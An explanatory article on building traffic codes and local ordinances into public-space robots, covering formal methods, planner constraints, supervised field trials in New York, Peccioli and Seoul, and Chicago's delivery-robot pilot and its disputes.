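# Building traffic rules and other laws into robots tested in public

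## What it means to build a law into a robot

Companies and universities test delivery robots, research robots and automated vehicles on streets, sidewalks and squares. These tests among the public are called field trials. Traffic codes and local ordinances already apply in these places, but developers build only a small part of that law into their machines as fixed limits.

The Wisconsin Legislature caps the speed of a delivery robot on a sidewalk at 10 miles per hour and requires its operator to run it "with due care". An engineer can enter the speed cap into the robot's software as a single number. No number corresponds to due care, which requires the robot to pass a man with a cane on an icy morning more slowly and at a greater distance than it would pass an empty bus shelter. Legal theorists call this vagueness open texture, meaning that applying the words to a case takes judgment. Other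 legislatures also mix the two kinds of rule. The Code of the District of Columbia's *Personal delivery device operation* combines a 10 mph cap with a duty to operate in a "safe and non-hazardous manner", and under the New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* a robot may not "unreasonably interfere" with pedestrians.

A static constraint is a limit on a robot's behaviour that developers fix before the robot runs and that applies whatever the robot's goal is. The 10 mph cap is a static constraint because it applies however late the delivery is. A preference for driving slowly near people is not one if a late delivery can outweigh it. A static constraint can depend on conditions that change. The rule "do not step off the curb on a red signal" is static even though the signal changes every minute.

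### Rules that developers already build in

Engineers built some traffic laws into driving software early. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes the traditional method, which treats speed limits and traffic lights as geometric obstacles in space and time. On a graph with time along the bottom and distance along the road up the side, a car's journey is a climbing line. A red light is a horizontal barrier at the height of the stop line, lasting from when the light turns red until it turns green. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the robot's next movements, looks for a line that avoids the barrier, much as it would avoid a parked truck. A speed limit restricts how steeply the line may climb. The *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) also includes bans on lane changes among the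 rules that engineers represent this way.

Esterle and colleagues say that the method does not scale to rules about the behaviour of several road users. German law, for example, forbids a driver to speed up while being overtaken. The other car's movements determine when the ban applies, and they may depend on what the robot does, so nobody can draw the forbidden region in advance.

Developers leave most of the remaining road code to learned behaviour or to people. Jian, Yu and colleagues write in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) that most driving models learn from data, and that their training includes nothing like the knowledge exam a human driver must pass. Explicit encoding has so far covered only parts of the road code, such as highway driving or basic signals. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), Manas,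 Keser and Knoll call it daunting to encode the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keep it current. Neither paper shows that commercial vehicles lack fixed rules, because a company can surround a learned model with them. The remaining questions are why developers leave out so many other laws, what makes those laws hard to encode, and where a built-in rule matters most to the people around the robot.

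### Where a rule can live

Developers can build a legal rule into a robot's map or speed cap, into its planner as a hard limit or as a penalty weighed against other goals, into a separate monitor, or into training data or written instructions. They can also leave a person to apply the rule. The choice matters most when the robot faces a situation that the rule's author did not foresee.

Rules that depend on location are well suited to a robot's map. The District of Columbia keeps delivery robots out of its Central Business District, and an engineer can turn that ban into a geofence, a boundary on the map that the robot may not cross. Speed caps belong on the map too, because they vary by place. The Iowa Legislature's *Areas of operation* (2023) sets a limit of 6 mph in pedestrian areas, while neighbouring Wisconsin allows 10 mph on sidewalks. The Arizona Legislature's *Areas of operation;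 speed limits* sets the limit in pedestrian areas at 12 mph but lets a local authority lower it to as little as 7. A robot can break such a rule without any software fault if its map is out of date. If an Arizona town lowers its cap on Monday and the company updates its map on Friday, the robot breaks the law for four days.

A hard limit in the planner removes options. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) give the example of a double yellow line, which a designer can encode as a boundary that no planned path may cross. In one of their scenarios, an obstacle blocks the lane, and the car can get around it only by crossing the line or driving onto the shoulder. If both lane boundaries are hard limits, the car stops and cannot continue, and the car and the obstacle block the road for everyone behind. Each further limit raises the chance that no permitted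 movement exists, which mathematicians call infeasibility.

The designer can instead put a price on breaking the rule. Planners of this type choose the steering that minimizes a total cost. One example from Gerdes and Thornton adds a charge for abrupt steering to a charge for straying from the path:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at a future moment i, δ is the steering angle, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each matters. A further term can add a penalty for every moment the car spends across the yellow line. With a low penalty the car goes around the obstacle, and with a very high one it stops. A pure penalty is not a static constraint, because a strong enough competing goal can outweigh it. In an unforeseen situation this planner still produces an action, but it applies a penalty that somebody chose with other situations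 in mind. The designer cannot simply make the penalty enormous, because weights of very different sizes can produce rapidly changing or extreme commands, as Gerdes and Thornton warn. They describe a compromise, the soft constraint, which acts as a hard limit until no permitted movement remains and then becomes a very high penalty. Thornton's Stanford dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, compared rule-based and penalty-based designs using an actual vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

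A runtime monitor checks a robot's behaviour against rules while the robot operates, but does not choose its movements. Manas and colleagues explain that if a planned path fails the check, the system rejects the path or a safety supervisor intervenes. The monitor will miss any misconduct that no rule covers. It will also flag conduct that the law excuses, such as cautiously crossing a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, unless someone has written the exception into the rules.

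Learned behaviour contains no separate rule that an engineer can inspect or correct. In an unfamiliar situation the model does whatever its training makes likely, and the human driving it learns from includes bad examples. In the recorded traffic that Esterle and colleagues checked, roughly one lane change in four left no safe distance to the car behind. Some researchers therefore give a language model the text of the law and let it advise the planner. Jian and colleagues tested a preliminary step, matching 310 Chinese traffic provisions to the road situations they govern, using a taxonomy of 227 categories. Without special training, the language model found about 96 percent of the correct categories, but only 19 percent of the categories it proposed were correct. It tended to attach "intersection" to provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights. The researchers' own method raised the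 share of correct proposals to 76 percent.

Finally, people can apply the rule themselves. Wisconsin requires the operator to control or monitor the robot, so a person can exercise the due care that the software lacks. People handle surprises better than software does, but only if enough people are available. Remote assistance, in which a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself, had too few staff in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews 2026, in Issues in Science and Technology) describes how a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop. The cars followed this rule, which was sound for one car at one intersection, but they also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests overwhelmed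 the staff. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and workers had to retrieve 64 cars by hand.

### One crossing rule in machine terms

When the Wisconsin Legislature allowed delivery robots in crosswalks in 2017, it extended the "Don't walk" rule to them. A robot may not start crossing against the signal, but if it is already partway across after starting on the walk signal, it may continue to the sidewalk.

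Formalization means rewriting such a rule in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check it. The work starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the world. Two are enough here: *against* ("the signal forbids crossing") and *on-road* ("the robot is in the roadway"). Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time, connects them. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, explain its main operators, among them "always", "next" and "until"; some versions also allow deadlines, such as coming to a stop within five seconds. A natural first attempt at the Wisconsin rule would be:

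always (*against* → not *on-road*)

This version is wrong. If the signal changes while the robot is halfway across, the robot breaks the formula wherever it goes until it reaches the far curb. A planner with the formula as a hard limit would find no permitted movement, and a runtime monitor would report an offence that the legislators had expressly excused. The formula has to forbid the start of the crossing:

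always (*against* and not *on-road* → next not *on-road*)

Whenever the signal forbids crossing and the robot is off the roadway, the robot must still be off the roadway a moment later. The rule does not apply to a robot that is already partway across, which may finish crossing. Esterle and colleagues write German traffic rules in the same form, with a premise that defines when the rule applies, including any exceptions, and a conclusion that the driver must satisfy.

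A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. "Keep off the roadway while the signal forbids crossing" is defeasible because the permission to finish crossing overrides it. A single exception is easy to write into the formula's premise, but a long list makes the formula hard to read and maintain. Manas and colleagues describe an alternative, the rulebook, which keeps the rules separate and ranks them. When the robot cannot satisfy two rules at once, it follows the higher-ranked one.

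To apply the formula, the robot's software has to decide from sensor data whether the signal is against the robot. Deciding from sensor data whether a predicate is true is called grounding. Wisconsin's rule covers both flashing and steady signals. A camera image taken while a flashing signal is dark shows no lit signal, so the software has to combine several images to decide whether *against* is true. If it decides wrongly, the robot can break the law even while satisfying the formula.

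Open texture is a problem again at this stage. An engineer could put a predicate called *careful* in a flawless formula, but would still have to define when it is true. The German phrase about dense traffic has no official figure that a vehicle could use, so Esterle and colleagues defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. Safe-distance rules require a similar decision. The engineers' choice may be reasonable, but a court need not agree with it.

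### Law, permit conditions and social norms

A law binds everyone in the class it covers. Under the Wisconsin Legislature's 2017 act, for example, the maximum penalty for breaching the duties for sidewalk robots is $20. A permit condition binds an operator in return for permission to run robots in a particular place. Moe and Andrews suggest that cities could write parts of the draft ISO 4448 standards into permits for delivery robots. Those standards cover how robots should behave on sidewalks and have no direct legal force in the United States. Draft international standards of this kind include a "shy distance" that robots should keep from people. Other road users, rather than officials, enforce social norms, by honking or staring. Mehdipour and colleagues use "rules of the road" for both traffic laws and informal expectations. This is convenient for an engineer who wants one list of requirements,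 but requirements on the list can conflict.

Speeding is a familiar case where traffic law conflicts with how people drive. Gerdes and Thornton observe that a driver who keeps to the limit in the left lane of a highway may soon learn that others expect a higher speed. Google's engineers at one time programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the posted limit when the operator commanded it. Manas and colleagues give a practical reason for some flexibility: a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop may wait indefinitely, and aggressive drivers may exploit a vehicle that they know follows the rules strictly. Stanford HAI's *designing ethical self driving cars* argues instead that a company has no legal basis for copying human speeding and that only the need to avoid a collision justifies breaking a traffic rule. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the case for edging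 forward does little to justify speeding. Edging forward shows other drivers what the car is about to do, whereas speeding mostly saves time.

German law also forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that it impedes traffic. Esterle and colleagues cite a formalization of this rule that compares a vehicle's speed with the average speed of the cars around it. If those cars are all well over the speed limit, a robot that keeps to the limit can fail the test, so whoever encodes both rules has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

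## Research robots in squares and streets: New York and Peccioli

In 2022 and 2023 a team from Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus, ran two motorized trash barrels in public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Hidden researchers steered the barrels, which appeared to move by themselves. The barrels rolled up to people at café tables, waited for their trash and moved on. Their software contained no traffic law, and the team relied on the researchers steering them to obey the law.

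A robot tested in the Italian town of Peccioli in 2010 drove itself on streets open to cars, so its organizers had to make other arrangements. The governments of Japan and South Korea have relaxed the law for robot trials.

### Trash barrels in New York

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes the Manhattan trial. Over two weeks in autumn 2022, the team ran a gray barrel for general waste and a blue one for recycling on southern Astor Place, a plaza with a coffee shop, public tables and heavy foot traffic. Two operators sat near the edge of the seating area, each steering one barrel with a game controller. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person plays the part of the machine.

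The operators had instructions to keep the barrels from running into tables or people, not to accelerate towards anyone at short distance, and to respond to people's requests. They could also "offer" a barrel to someone finishing a burger. Beyond that they used their own judgment. These instructions resemble the "due care" of the Wisconsin statute and are just as vague. Nobody had to define "short distance" in metres because the operators could judge it themselves.

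*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes how the operator's joystick commands reached the barrel's wheels. One program read the joysticks, another converted their position into a forward speed and a turning speed, and a third, running on the barrel, passed these speeds to the motors. None of the programs checked where the barrel was or who stood in front of it, so if an operator had steered it off the curb against a red signal, the software would have carried out the command.

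The barrels had two static constraints, neither of which came from a statute. The first was that the motors ran only while the operator held down a button, so letting go stopped the barrel at once. The second was a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that cut the motors if no command arrived for one second. The team added it because, in early tests, a barrel that left radio range just before a stop command kept executing the previous command. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a barrel could still roll about 1.4 metres before the timer acted. Both constraints could only stop the barrel, so neither would prevent it from halting in front of an emergency exit, where it may be an unlawful obstruction.

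The team obtained written permission from the business improvement districts, the local bodies that manage the plazas, and a certificate of insurance against accidental damage. The negotiations also changed the choice of robot. The researchers had proposed robotic chairs that would invite people to sit down, but moving chairs might have hurt someone. The plaza's owner favoured trash barrels, which people can use without touching them, so the team did not need a rule to prevent such injuries.

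Cornell's institutional review board, the committee that reviews the university's research on people, approved the study. It waived parts of the informed consent requirement on the grounds that the risk was minimal, the study would not be feasible otherwise, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights. The researchers asked people who had used the barrels for verbal consent afterwards, but did not ask those who only walked past.

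The operators also had to avoid lying. Occasionally a bystander, unaware of who they were, talked to them about the barrels. Answering "we don't know who owns them" would have turned the project into a deception study, which has its own ethical requirements. After consulting the review board's office, the team decided to tell such people that the barrels were part of a university study and offer to answer further questions later.

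The federal regulation on research with human subjects is the only legislation that either paper cites. Neither paper states who was responsible for obeying traffic rules and for the ordinary duty not to injure people through carelessness, but this fell to the operators and the university behind them, because nobody else decided how the barrels moved. The operators had no live video or sound from the barrels, so they had to judge distances from their seats and could not properly follow what people said to the machines.

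Passers-by threw trash into the robot barrels, talked to them, and showed strangers how to use them. Bu and colleagues drew on 274 recorded interactions and interviews with 65 individuals or groups. They concluded that people wanted to know who had put the barrels there and why. Many asked whether the camera on the rim was recording and who could see the video. Hardly anyone asked how the barrels worked. People who disliked the barrels tended to leave or refuse an interview, so the interviews probably make the public seem friendlier than it was.

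Conflicts arose even with a person controlling the robots. When the team temporarily moved to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle and several pharmacies nearby, people complained that the robots put them at risk. Bu and colleagues attribute the complaints to the robots disrupting unwritten rules about how pedestrians moved through the space.

### DustCart in Peccioli

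From June 15 to August 7, 2010, a robot called DustCart collected household waste from 35 users in Peccioli, a medieval hill town in Tuscany with about 5,000 inhabitants. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011) took part in the trial and reported on its legal and social aspects. Residents called a toll-free number, and a central system sent the robot and texted them its arrival time. They chose the type of waste on a touch screen and put the bag in the container, and DustCart drove it to a discharge site. The robot worked on 47 days, made 382 collections and covered 114.6 kilometres.

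Unlike the New York barrels, DustCart controlled its own movements. It located itself with the help of wireless beacons along the route, and its sensors detected obstacles, including moving pedestrians and bicycles. Salvini and colleagues describe this as "complete autonomy", but people watched from a control station and could intervene. In Vision Systems Design's *Europe shows its first mobile robotic bin-on-call*, a project representative lists closed-circuit television supervision among the safeguards.

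A robot can avoid every pedestrian and still break traffic law by travelling on the wrong side of the road. For DustCart, it was unclear which rules even applied. *An Investigation on Legal Regulations for Robot Deployment in Urban Areas* (Frediani, 2010) examined Italian administrative, criminal and civil law, using two street-cleaning robots as the case study. The major problem was that Italian law had no classification for autonomous mobile robots on public roads, because they had no human driver. For the same reason, DustCart fell outside the compulsory insurance for road vehicles, and the team had to arrange its own cover for an extra premium of about 800 euros. The policy did not cover damage to the robot itself.

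Civil and criminal law posed fewer problems. According to Frediani, the robots still counted as property despite their autonomy, so they could not be personally liable for harm. If DustCart had broken a shop window, the shopkeeper would have had to claim against a person or an organization, as with damage caused by a handcart.

The organizers also adapted the street. They gave DustCart its own lane along a route of about 300 metres and put up signs warning of the cameras, as the Italian data protection code required. On Tuesdays, when a market occupied the area, the service started at 3 p.m. instead of 8 a.m. This kept the robot out of the market crowd, so nobody had to program it to behave well there. The town held two public meetings to explain the trial and train users. In his slides *Autonomous Systems and Robot Companions*, Paolo Dario, one of the roboticists behind the project, called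 the agreement with the municipality crucial for legal authorizations and insurance.

In *Urban Robotics*, Woo, Whittington and Arkin (2018) suggest that the design of a robot's surroundings may matter as much as its hardware and software, and argue that cities should therefore have a say in how companies test robots. The Peccioli trial supports this point but also shows its limits. It had no accidents, but traffic congestion was one of its main problems because the streets were too narrow for both cars and a robot lane. The legal arrangements were valid only for a temporary test.

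### Trials under relaxed law

Japan has used special zones for robot trials since the early 2000s. Within a zone, the authorities relax selected rules that would otherwise hinder tests in public places. Where a rule is relaxed, neither the operator nor the software has to comply with it in full.

South Korea has similarly made room for delivery robots. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, report that the transport ministry exempted them from road traffic regulations for two years, and that robots began operating under the exemption in Seoul and other large cities in July 2023. The researchers walked alongside the robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul. At the busier site, where the robots crossed an intersection with traffic signals, a company employee monitored them from a distance.

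The exemption removed legal duties but not the situations they exist for. Commuters looking at their phones often didn't see the knee-high robots until the last moment. The robots rarely moved out of anyone's way. They sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by", and people stepped aside. A trial under relaxed law can therefore get pedestrians used to yielding to robots before any legislature has decided who should yield.

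In Germany, the same announcement might need a permit. Lena Fiedler, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, writes in *What's appropriate?!* that autonomous robots in traffic may use only specific acoustic devices, and only as a warning. By her account, the rules generally prohibit voice output, even a "hello", without a special permit. She doesn't name a statute.

If she is right, the rule is among the easiest in this field to build in. An engineer can disconnect the loudspeaker and leave the warning device in place. The rule is harder to build in if the robot may speak, but only to give warnings. "Let me pass by" warns a pedestrian that a robot is coming, but it also asks for a favour, and putting "hello" in front of it adds a greeting. Somebody would have to decide whether the whole sentence counts as a warning. The rule is also awkward for researchers who want to study how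 people respond to a robot's greeting. They are more likely to apply for the permit than to build in the prohibition.

### Why the trials leave the law out

In New York, the operators did the work that built-in rules would have done. Bu and colleagues explain that each barrel needed only a small computer because the operators handled planning and control. They do not mention the law, so applying their explanation to it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The explanation fits DustCart less well, because an operator who steers a robot decides every movement, while a supervisor at a screen has to notice a mistake in time to correct it. Supervision also depends on having enough staff, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

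The choice of site also affects how much of the law is relevant, because most of the road code doesn't apply in a plaza without lanes or traffic signals. No researcher gives this as a reason for leaving traffic rules out of a robot, and the evidence for it is mixed. The explanation fits Astor Place well, but in Peccioli the organizers chose the busiest part of town so that people would notice the robot. The lane and the Tuesday timetable simplified the setting there, but cars still used the streets.

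Researchers are most explicit about what they want to learn. The New York team wanted to see how people respond to service robots when no sign explains them, and whether a barrel could apply a traffic rule had no bearing on that. Practical advice in the field reflects the same priorities. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) drew on their own experience and interviews with six other researchers to compile the 48 topics in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. These include approval from site authorities, consent, data protection, staff to handle the robot, and access to emergency exits. The checklist also covers robot programming, with particular attention to safe movement, but none of the topics they describe includes encoding traffic law. This is only indirect evidence about motives, because a checklist built from experience would also omit a task that everyone had neglected.

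For Peccioli, the unsettled legal category probably mattered more. A programmer who does not know whether a robot is a vehicle or something closer to a pedestrian cannot tell whether it belongs on the roadway or the sidewalk. The problem also existed in France, where Planète Robots' *Les robots coursiers des objets roulants non identifies* (2017) found delivery robots neither expressly forbidden nor expressly authorized. Frediani identifies the gap in classification, but it is again an inference that this gap led to the missing software rules. The gap also explains only part of the omission, because the data protection code applied to DustCart's cameras whatever the robot was, and the organizers complied by putting up signs. In New York, neither paper treats the barrels' legal category as a problem, and several American states have since settled the category of delivery robots by statute.

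The effort of encoding the rules is the least documented reason for leaving them out. None of these researchers gives a figure for it, so it can only be estimated and compared with the length of the trials. The New York barrels spent about 20 hours in the field over two years. Even the Wisconsin crossing rule needs a carefully written formula and software that can recognize a flashing signal. If one engineer spent two 40-hour weeks on that rule, that would be four times the length of the New York field trial. The New York team also had more basic problems to solve, such as steering a barrel in a straight line and keeping small stones from lifting its drive wheels off the ground. Effort is a weaker reason for DustCart, which operated for 454 hours, and weaker still for a company that plans to run thousands of robots and can use the same code in all of them.

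### How much a supervised trial proves

If an operator makes the robot obey the law, a trial gives little evidence of how the robot would behave alone. This objection is decisive for the New York barrels, because operators controlled all their behavior. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the barrels may have shown different "personalities" as operators changed from day to day. The team did not claim to have tested an autonomous machine, so the objection applies to anyone who cites the trial as evidence that such robots are ready for public plazas.

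DustCart's record is better evidence because the robot did drive itself, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in 114.6 kilometres is then e^(−114.6r), which is still 5 percent when r is about 0.026, or one accident every 38 kilometres. A clean record over this distance therefore cannot rule out an accident every few weeks at the pace of the trial. An accident count also doesn't measure obedience to the law, since a robot that holds up traffic may break a rule without touching anyone. To judge DustCart's own conduct, one would also want to know how often the control station intervened and what would have happened otherwise. Salvini and colleagues themselves caution that the trial was short, took place under partly controlled conditions, and did not allow enough time to observe problems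 such as vandalism.

Supervised trials can still help the people who later write the rules. The complaints on the traffic island and the congestion in Peccioli revealed conflicts that a list of speed limits and signals would not have covered. The operators' choices are also useful data. Bu and colleagues advise teams to record the robot's speed, its surroundings and the people controlling it. With such records, an engineer could check whether a proposed rule, such as a maximum speed within two metres of a pedestrian, would have allowed what careful operators did.

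## Delivery robots on sidewalks: Chicago and the question of which law applies

In February 2026 about 100 delivery robots were working on Chicago's sidewalks, compared with two robotic trash barrels in the New York trial and one robot in Peccioli. Encoding the law is easier to justify for a fleet of this size, but engineers first have to know which rules apply to the robots. A vehicle law, a pedestrian law and a permit for one company can each set different rules for the same robot on the same sidewalk.

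### Chicago's pilot

The pilot grew out of a campus program in which the University of Illinois Chicago worked with Starship, an Estonian maker of six-wheeled delivery robots. Grocery Dive reported that after more than a year, the university approached the city about expanding into the surrounding community.

The City Council approved a wider pilot in 2022. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, the council's amendment to the municipal code defines the devices and allows them on sidewalks and in crosswalks. It forbids anyone to operate one without a permit or outside the zones in the permit rules. The amendment gave the robots their own legal category, which DustCart never had in Italy. The council left the detailed operating rules to the terms of an Emerging Business Permit, a temporary licence for businesses that fit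 no existing type. City officials issue those terms, so an engineer has to follow the permit as well as the code.

Such permits normally last two years and cannot be renewed. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, reported a proposal to give Coco Robotics, then the only operator, two more years. A spokesperson for the city's business department said the company and the city needed more time to test whether the business was viable. The pilot now ends in May 2027 unless the council acts.

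Coco received its licence in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched in September 2025. According to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), a person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves and people step in when necessary. Both companies said in CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* that their robots slow down near pedestrians and cannot exceed 5 mph. The speed cap is a static constraint, but slowing down near pedestrians is one only if the companies have set a fixed distance and speed for it.

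The permit also requires the companies to report injuries, and two city departments review the companies' monthly reports. Office staff can handle this reporting without any change to the robots' software.

### Two broken bus shelters

On a Sunday morning in March 2026, a Serve robot in West Town rolled into the side panel of a bus shelter and shattered it. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of a shelter in Old Town. Coco called its crash "rare" and "isolated" in The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, and said it was the company's first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. Serve said it was reviewing what had happened. The city held both companies responsible for the repair costs.

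Uncertainty about the law did not cause these crashes. No legal category permits a delivery robot to break a bus shelter, and "do not enter space that a solid object occupies" is one of the simplest static constraints for a planner. Serve's Dan Blackman said in CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* that the robots could already detect inanimate objects. If so, the problem was probably grounding, in this case recognizing the glass as a solid object. Clear glass is hard to detect because a camera records the scene behind it and laser light can pass straight through. This is an inference, since the companies' statements give no cause. Remote monitoring did not prevent the Coco crash.

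Coco and Serve reported only a few safety incidents in Chicago for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel. Some incidents in the city's records involved damage to the robots or mischief against them. Someone recovered a Coco robot from a canal in July, and people apparently flipped three Serve robots in December.

Residents have reported many more incidents than the companies have. Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, started a petition in summer 2025 asking the city to pause the program until it had released safety and accessibility data, held a public hearing and set clear rules. The petition form has an optional field for incidents, and by February 2026 it had collected around 850 reports, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the companies' count, because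 it includes robots that merely stood in the way, and people who sign a protest are not a random sample of pedestrians. The companies' count has a weakness too, because the companies describe the incidents themselves. One man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot on his way to catch a bus. A Serve representative said he had "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim on his behalf.

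Serve's spokesperson also argues, in Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), that the robots make streets safer for pedestrians and cyclists by replacing two-ton cars. This is a fair point about the city as a whole, if the robots do replace car trips. It is less persuasive to people on the sidewalk, where delivery cars did not drive. Kyle Lucas of the advocacy group Better Streets Chicago said after the crashes that no vehicles were roaming the sidewalks and smashing bus shelters before the robots came.

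In December 2025 Chicago added a category for the robots to 311, its service for non-emergency complaints. In February 2026 Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let either company expand further in his ward, after 83.7 percent of those who answered his survey strongly disagreed with expansion. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority* reports more than 750 responses, though people chose whether to answer. After the shelter crashes, Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works and what needs improvement. Serve has since expanded to the South Side.

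By October 2026 the petition had more than 4,600 names. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* describes two class actions alleging that the robots' cameras collect facial and hand data in violation of Illinois' biometric privacy law. Both companies deny the allegations. As with DustCart's cameras in Italy, the dispute does not depend on whether the robot counts as a vehicle or a pedestrian.

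### Vehicle, pedestrian or neither

Most traffic rules depend on the robot's legal category. The category determines which signals the robot follows, whether drivers must yield to it in a crosswalk, and whether it belongs on the roadway or the sidewalk, a question that was unsettled in Peccioli. An engineer who assumes the wrong category may build in a complete and consistent set of rules that do not apply to the robot.

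A Moscow court annulled a fine of 300,000 roubles after finding that a delivery robot is not a vehicle under the traffic code. A company that had built vehicle rules into such a robot would have restricted it without legal need. Engineers would still have to work out which rules apply, because a machine that is not a vehicle is not automatically a pedestrian.

In 2022 Tech Monitor counted at least 20 American states with laws on delivery robots, many of them passed after close consultation with companies such as FedEx and Amazon. Several treat the robots much like pedestrians. Pennsylvania, for example, gives them pedestrians' rights. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor of law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, thinks this approach helps because courts can draw on decades of law to decide who is liable after an accident.

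Pedestrian status is less useful to an engineer. Much of the law on pedestrians requires reasonable care, a standard that a court applies after something has gone wrong. Traffic codes also rarely give one pedestrian priority over another, so pedestrian status alone does not determine whether a robot goes first on the sidewalk. Smith describes many of the new state laws as closer to principles or frameworks than to legal codes.

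The speed caps in these laws are clearer. Tech Monitor gives sidewalk limits of 12 mph in Pennsylvania, 7 mph in Maryland and 6 mph in Washington State. Many state laws also override local authority, so a city with unusually narrow sidewalks may be unable to lower the limit.

In Europe, companies more often had to ask for an exemption. The law firm Pinsent Masons surveyed 20 countries for Starship and found that only Austria explicitly allowed delivery robots to operate. Starship negotiated exemptions from traffic ordinances in Düsseldorf and Hamburg. An exemption applies to a particular operator or place. The company can build any conditions of the exemption into the robot, but may have to replace them when it moves to another city.

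Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has had a separate category for small remotely operated vehicles, which may use sidewalks at up to 6 km/h (nearly 4 mph). They follow rules much like those for pedestrians but must give way to pedestrians. Operators notify the prefectural authorities in advance instead of relying on a special zone.

### The rules in two American cities

Washington, D.C., and San Francisco regulate similar machines very differently. Washington's transportation department, DDOT, sets permit terms that it developed from a pilot that ended in 2018. San Francisco's conditions apply to tests and appear in the *ADD application*, the San Francisco Public Works form for testing "autonomous delivery devices" under the city's Public Works Code.

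| Subject | District of Columbia | San Francisco (tests) | Fixed limit or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 10 mph | At most 3 mph | Fixed limit |
| Weight | At most 90 pounds without cargo | Applicant supplies the manufacturer's specifications | Fixed when the robot is built |
| Place | Sidewalks, crosswalks and alleys | Districts zoned for production, design and repair, outside high-injury corridors | Fixed limit, if the map is accurate |
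| Pedestrians | Follow pedestrian rules, but always yield to pedestrians | Leave a path for pedestrians and people with disabilities, or use sidewalks with six feet of effective width | Six feet can be a fixed limit; yielding and leaving a path need judgment |

A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a robot moving at the 10 mph limit carries about eleven times as much energy as the same robot at the 3 mph limit.

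An engineer who works from the wrong text can get even a weight limit wrong. The version of the District's law in Counsel Stack's *District of Columbia Statutes* requires a robot to weigh less than 50 pounds without cargo, while DDOT's permit terms allow 90, so a 70-pound robot would meet only the permit limit. The statute also contains duties that no single number can express. A robot must not "interfere with pedestrian or bicycle traffic", and it must yield to vehicles approaching on a roadway that it enters. To build in the duty to yield, an engineer has to decide how close a vehicle must be to count as approaching.

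San Francisco's six-foot rule relies on a measurement of the sidewalk instead of a judgment about people. The alternative to that rule, a clear path for pedestrians, must also have room for all the robots under test and their operators at the same time. Chicago had a crowding problem on August 31, 2026, when several Coco robots clustered on a sidewalk as they left their station. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company blames an error that made the robots reroute simultaneously. Each robot may have kept to its speed cap and permitted zone throughout. To prevent the cluster, the company would have needed software that coordinates the whole fleet and limits the number of robots in one place.

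Los Angeles also replaces a vague word with a number. Under LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), a robot that stays inactive for up to an hour is "dwelling", and after that it is "parking". A timer is enough to distinguish the two, but it can't detect whether the robot is in someone's way. A robot that blocks a narrow sidewalk for ten minutes still counts as dwelling.

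### Who moves on a narrow sidewalk

In practice, people on the sidewalk often settle who goes first before any rule is applied. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, studied Starship's robots in two English towns, Milton Keynes and Northampton. Over three days between August 2022 and March 2023, two of the researchers recorded about 12 hours of video. They placed orders and followed the robots from shop to customer, and also followed robots they came across by chance. Pelikan made further observations during a week in Tallinn. The researchers then grouped clips of similar encounters and analysed how people adjusted to the robots.

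Most of the people Pelikan and colleagues filmed paid the robots little attention. Conspicuous encounters were only a small part of what happened. In one, a passer-by grabbed a robot's antenna, and in another, excited children stood in a robot's path to inspect it. Pelikan and colleagues conclude that people on the street in effect "granted passage" to the robots, keeping the way clear through ordinary adjustments.

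The study shows how people make room for robots, but a few days of video cannot establish how often they do. People may also react differently in a city where the robots are new. Milton Keynes had a fleet of almost 200 delivery robots, according to Tech Monitor, so many residents had probably encountered one before.

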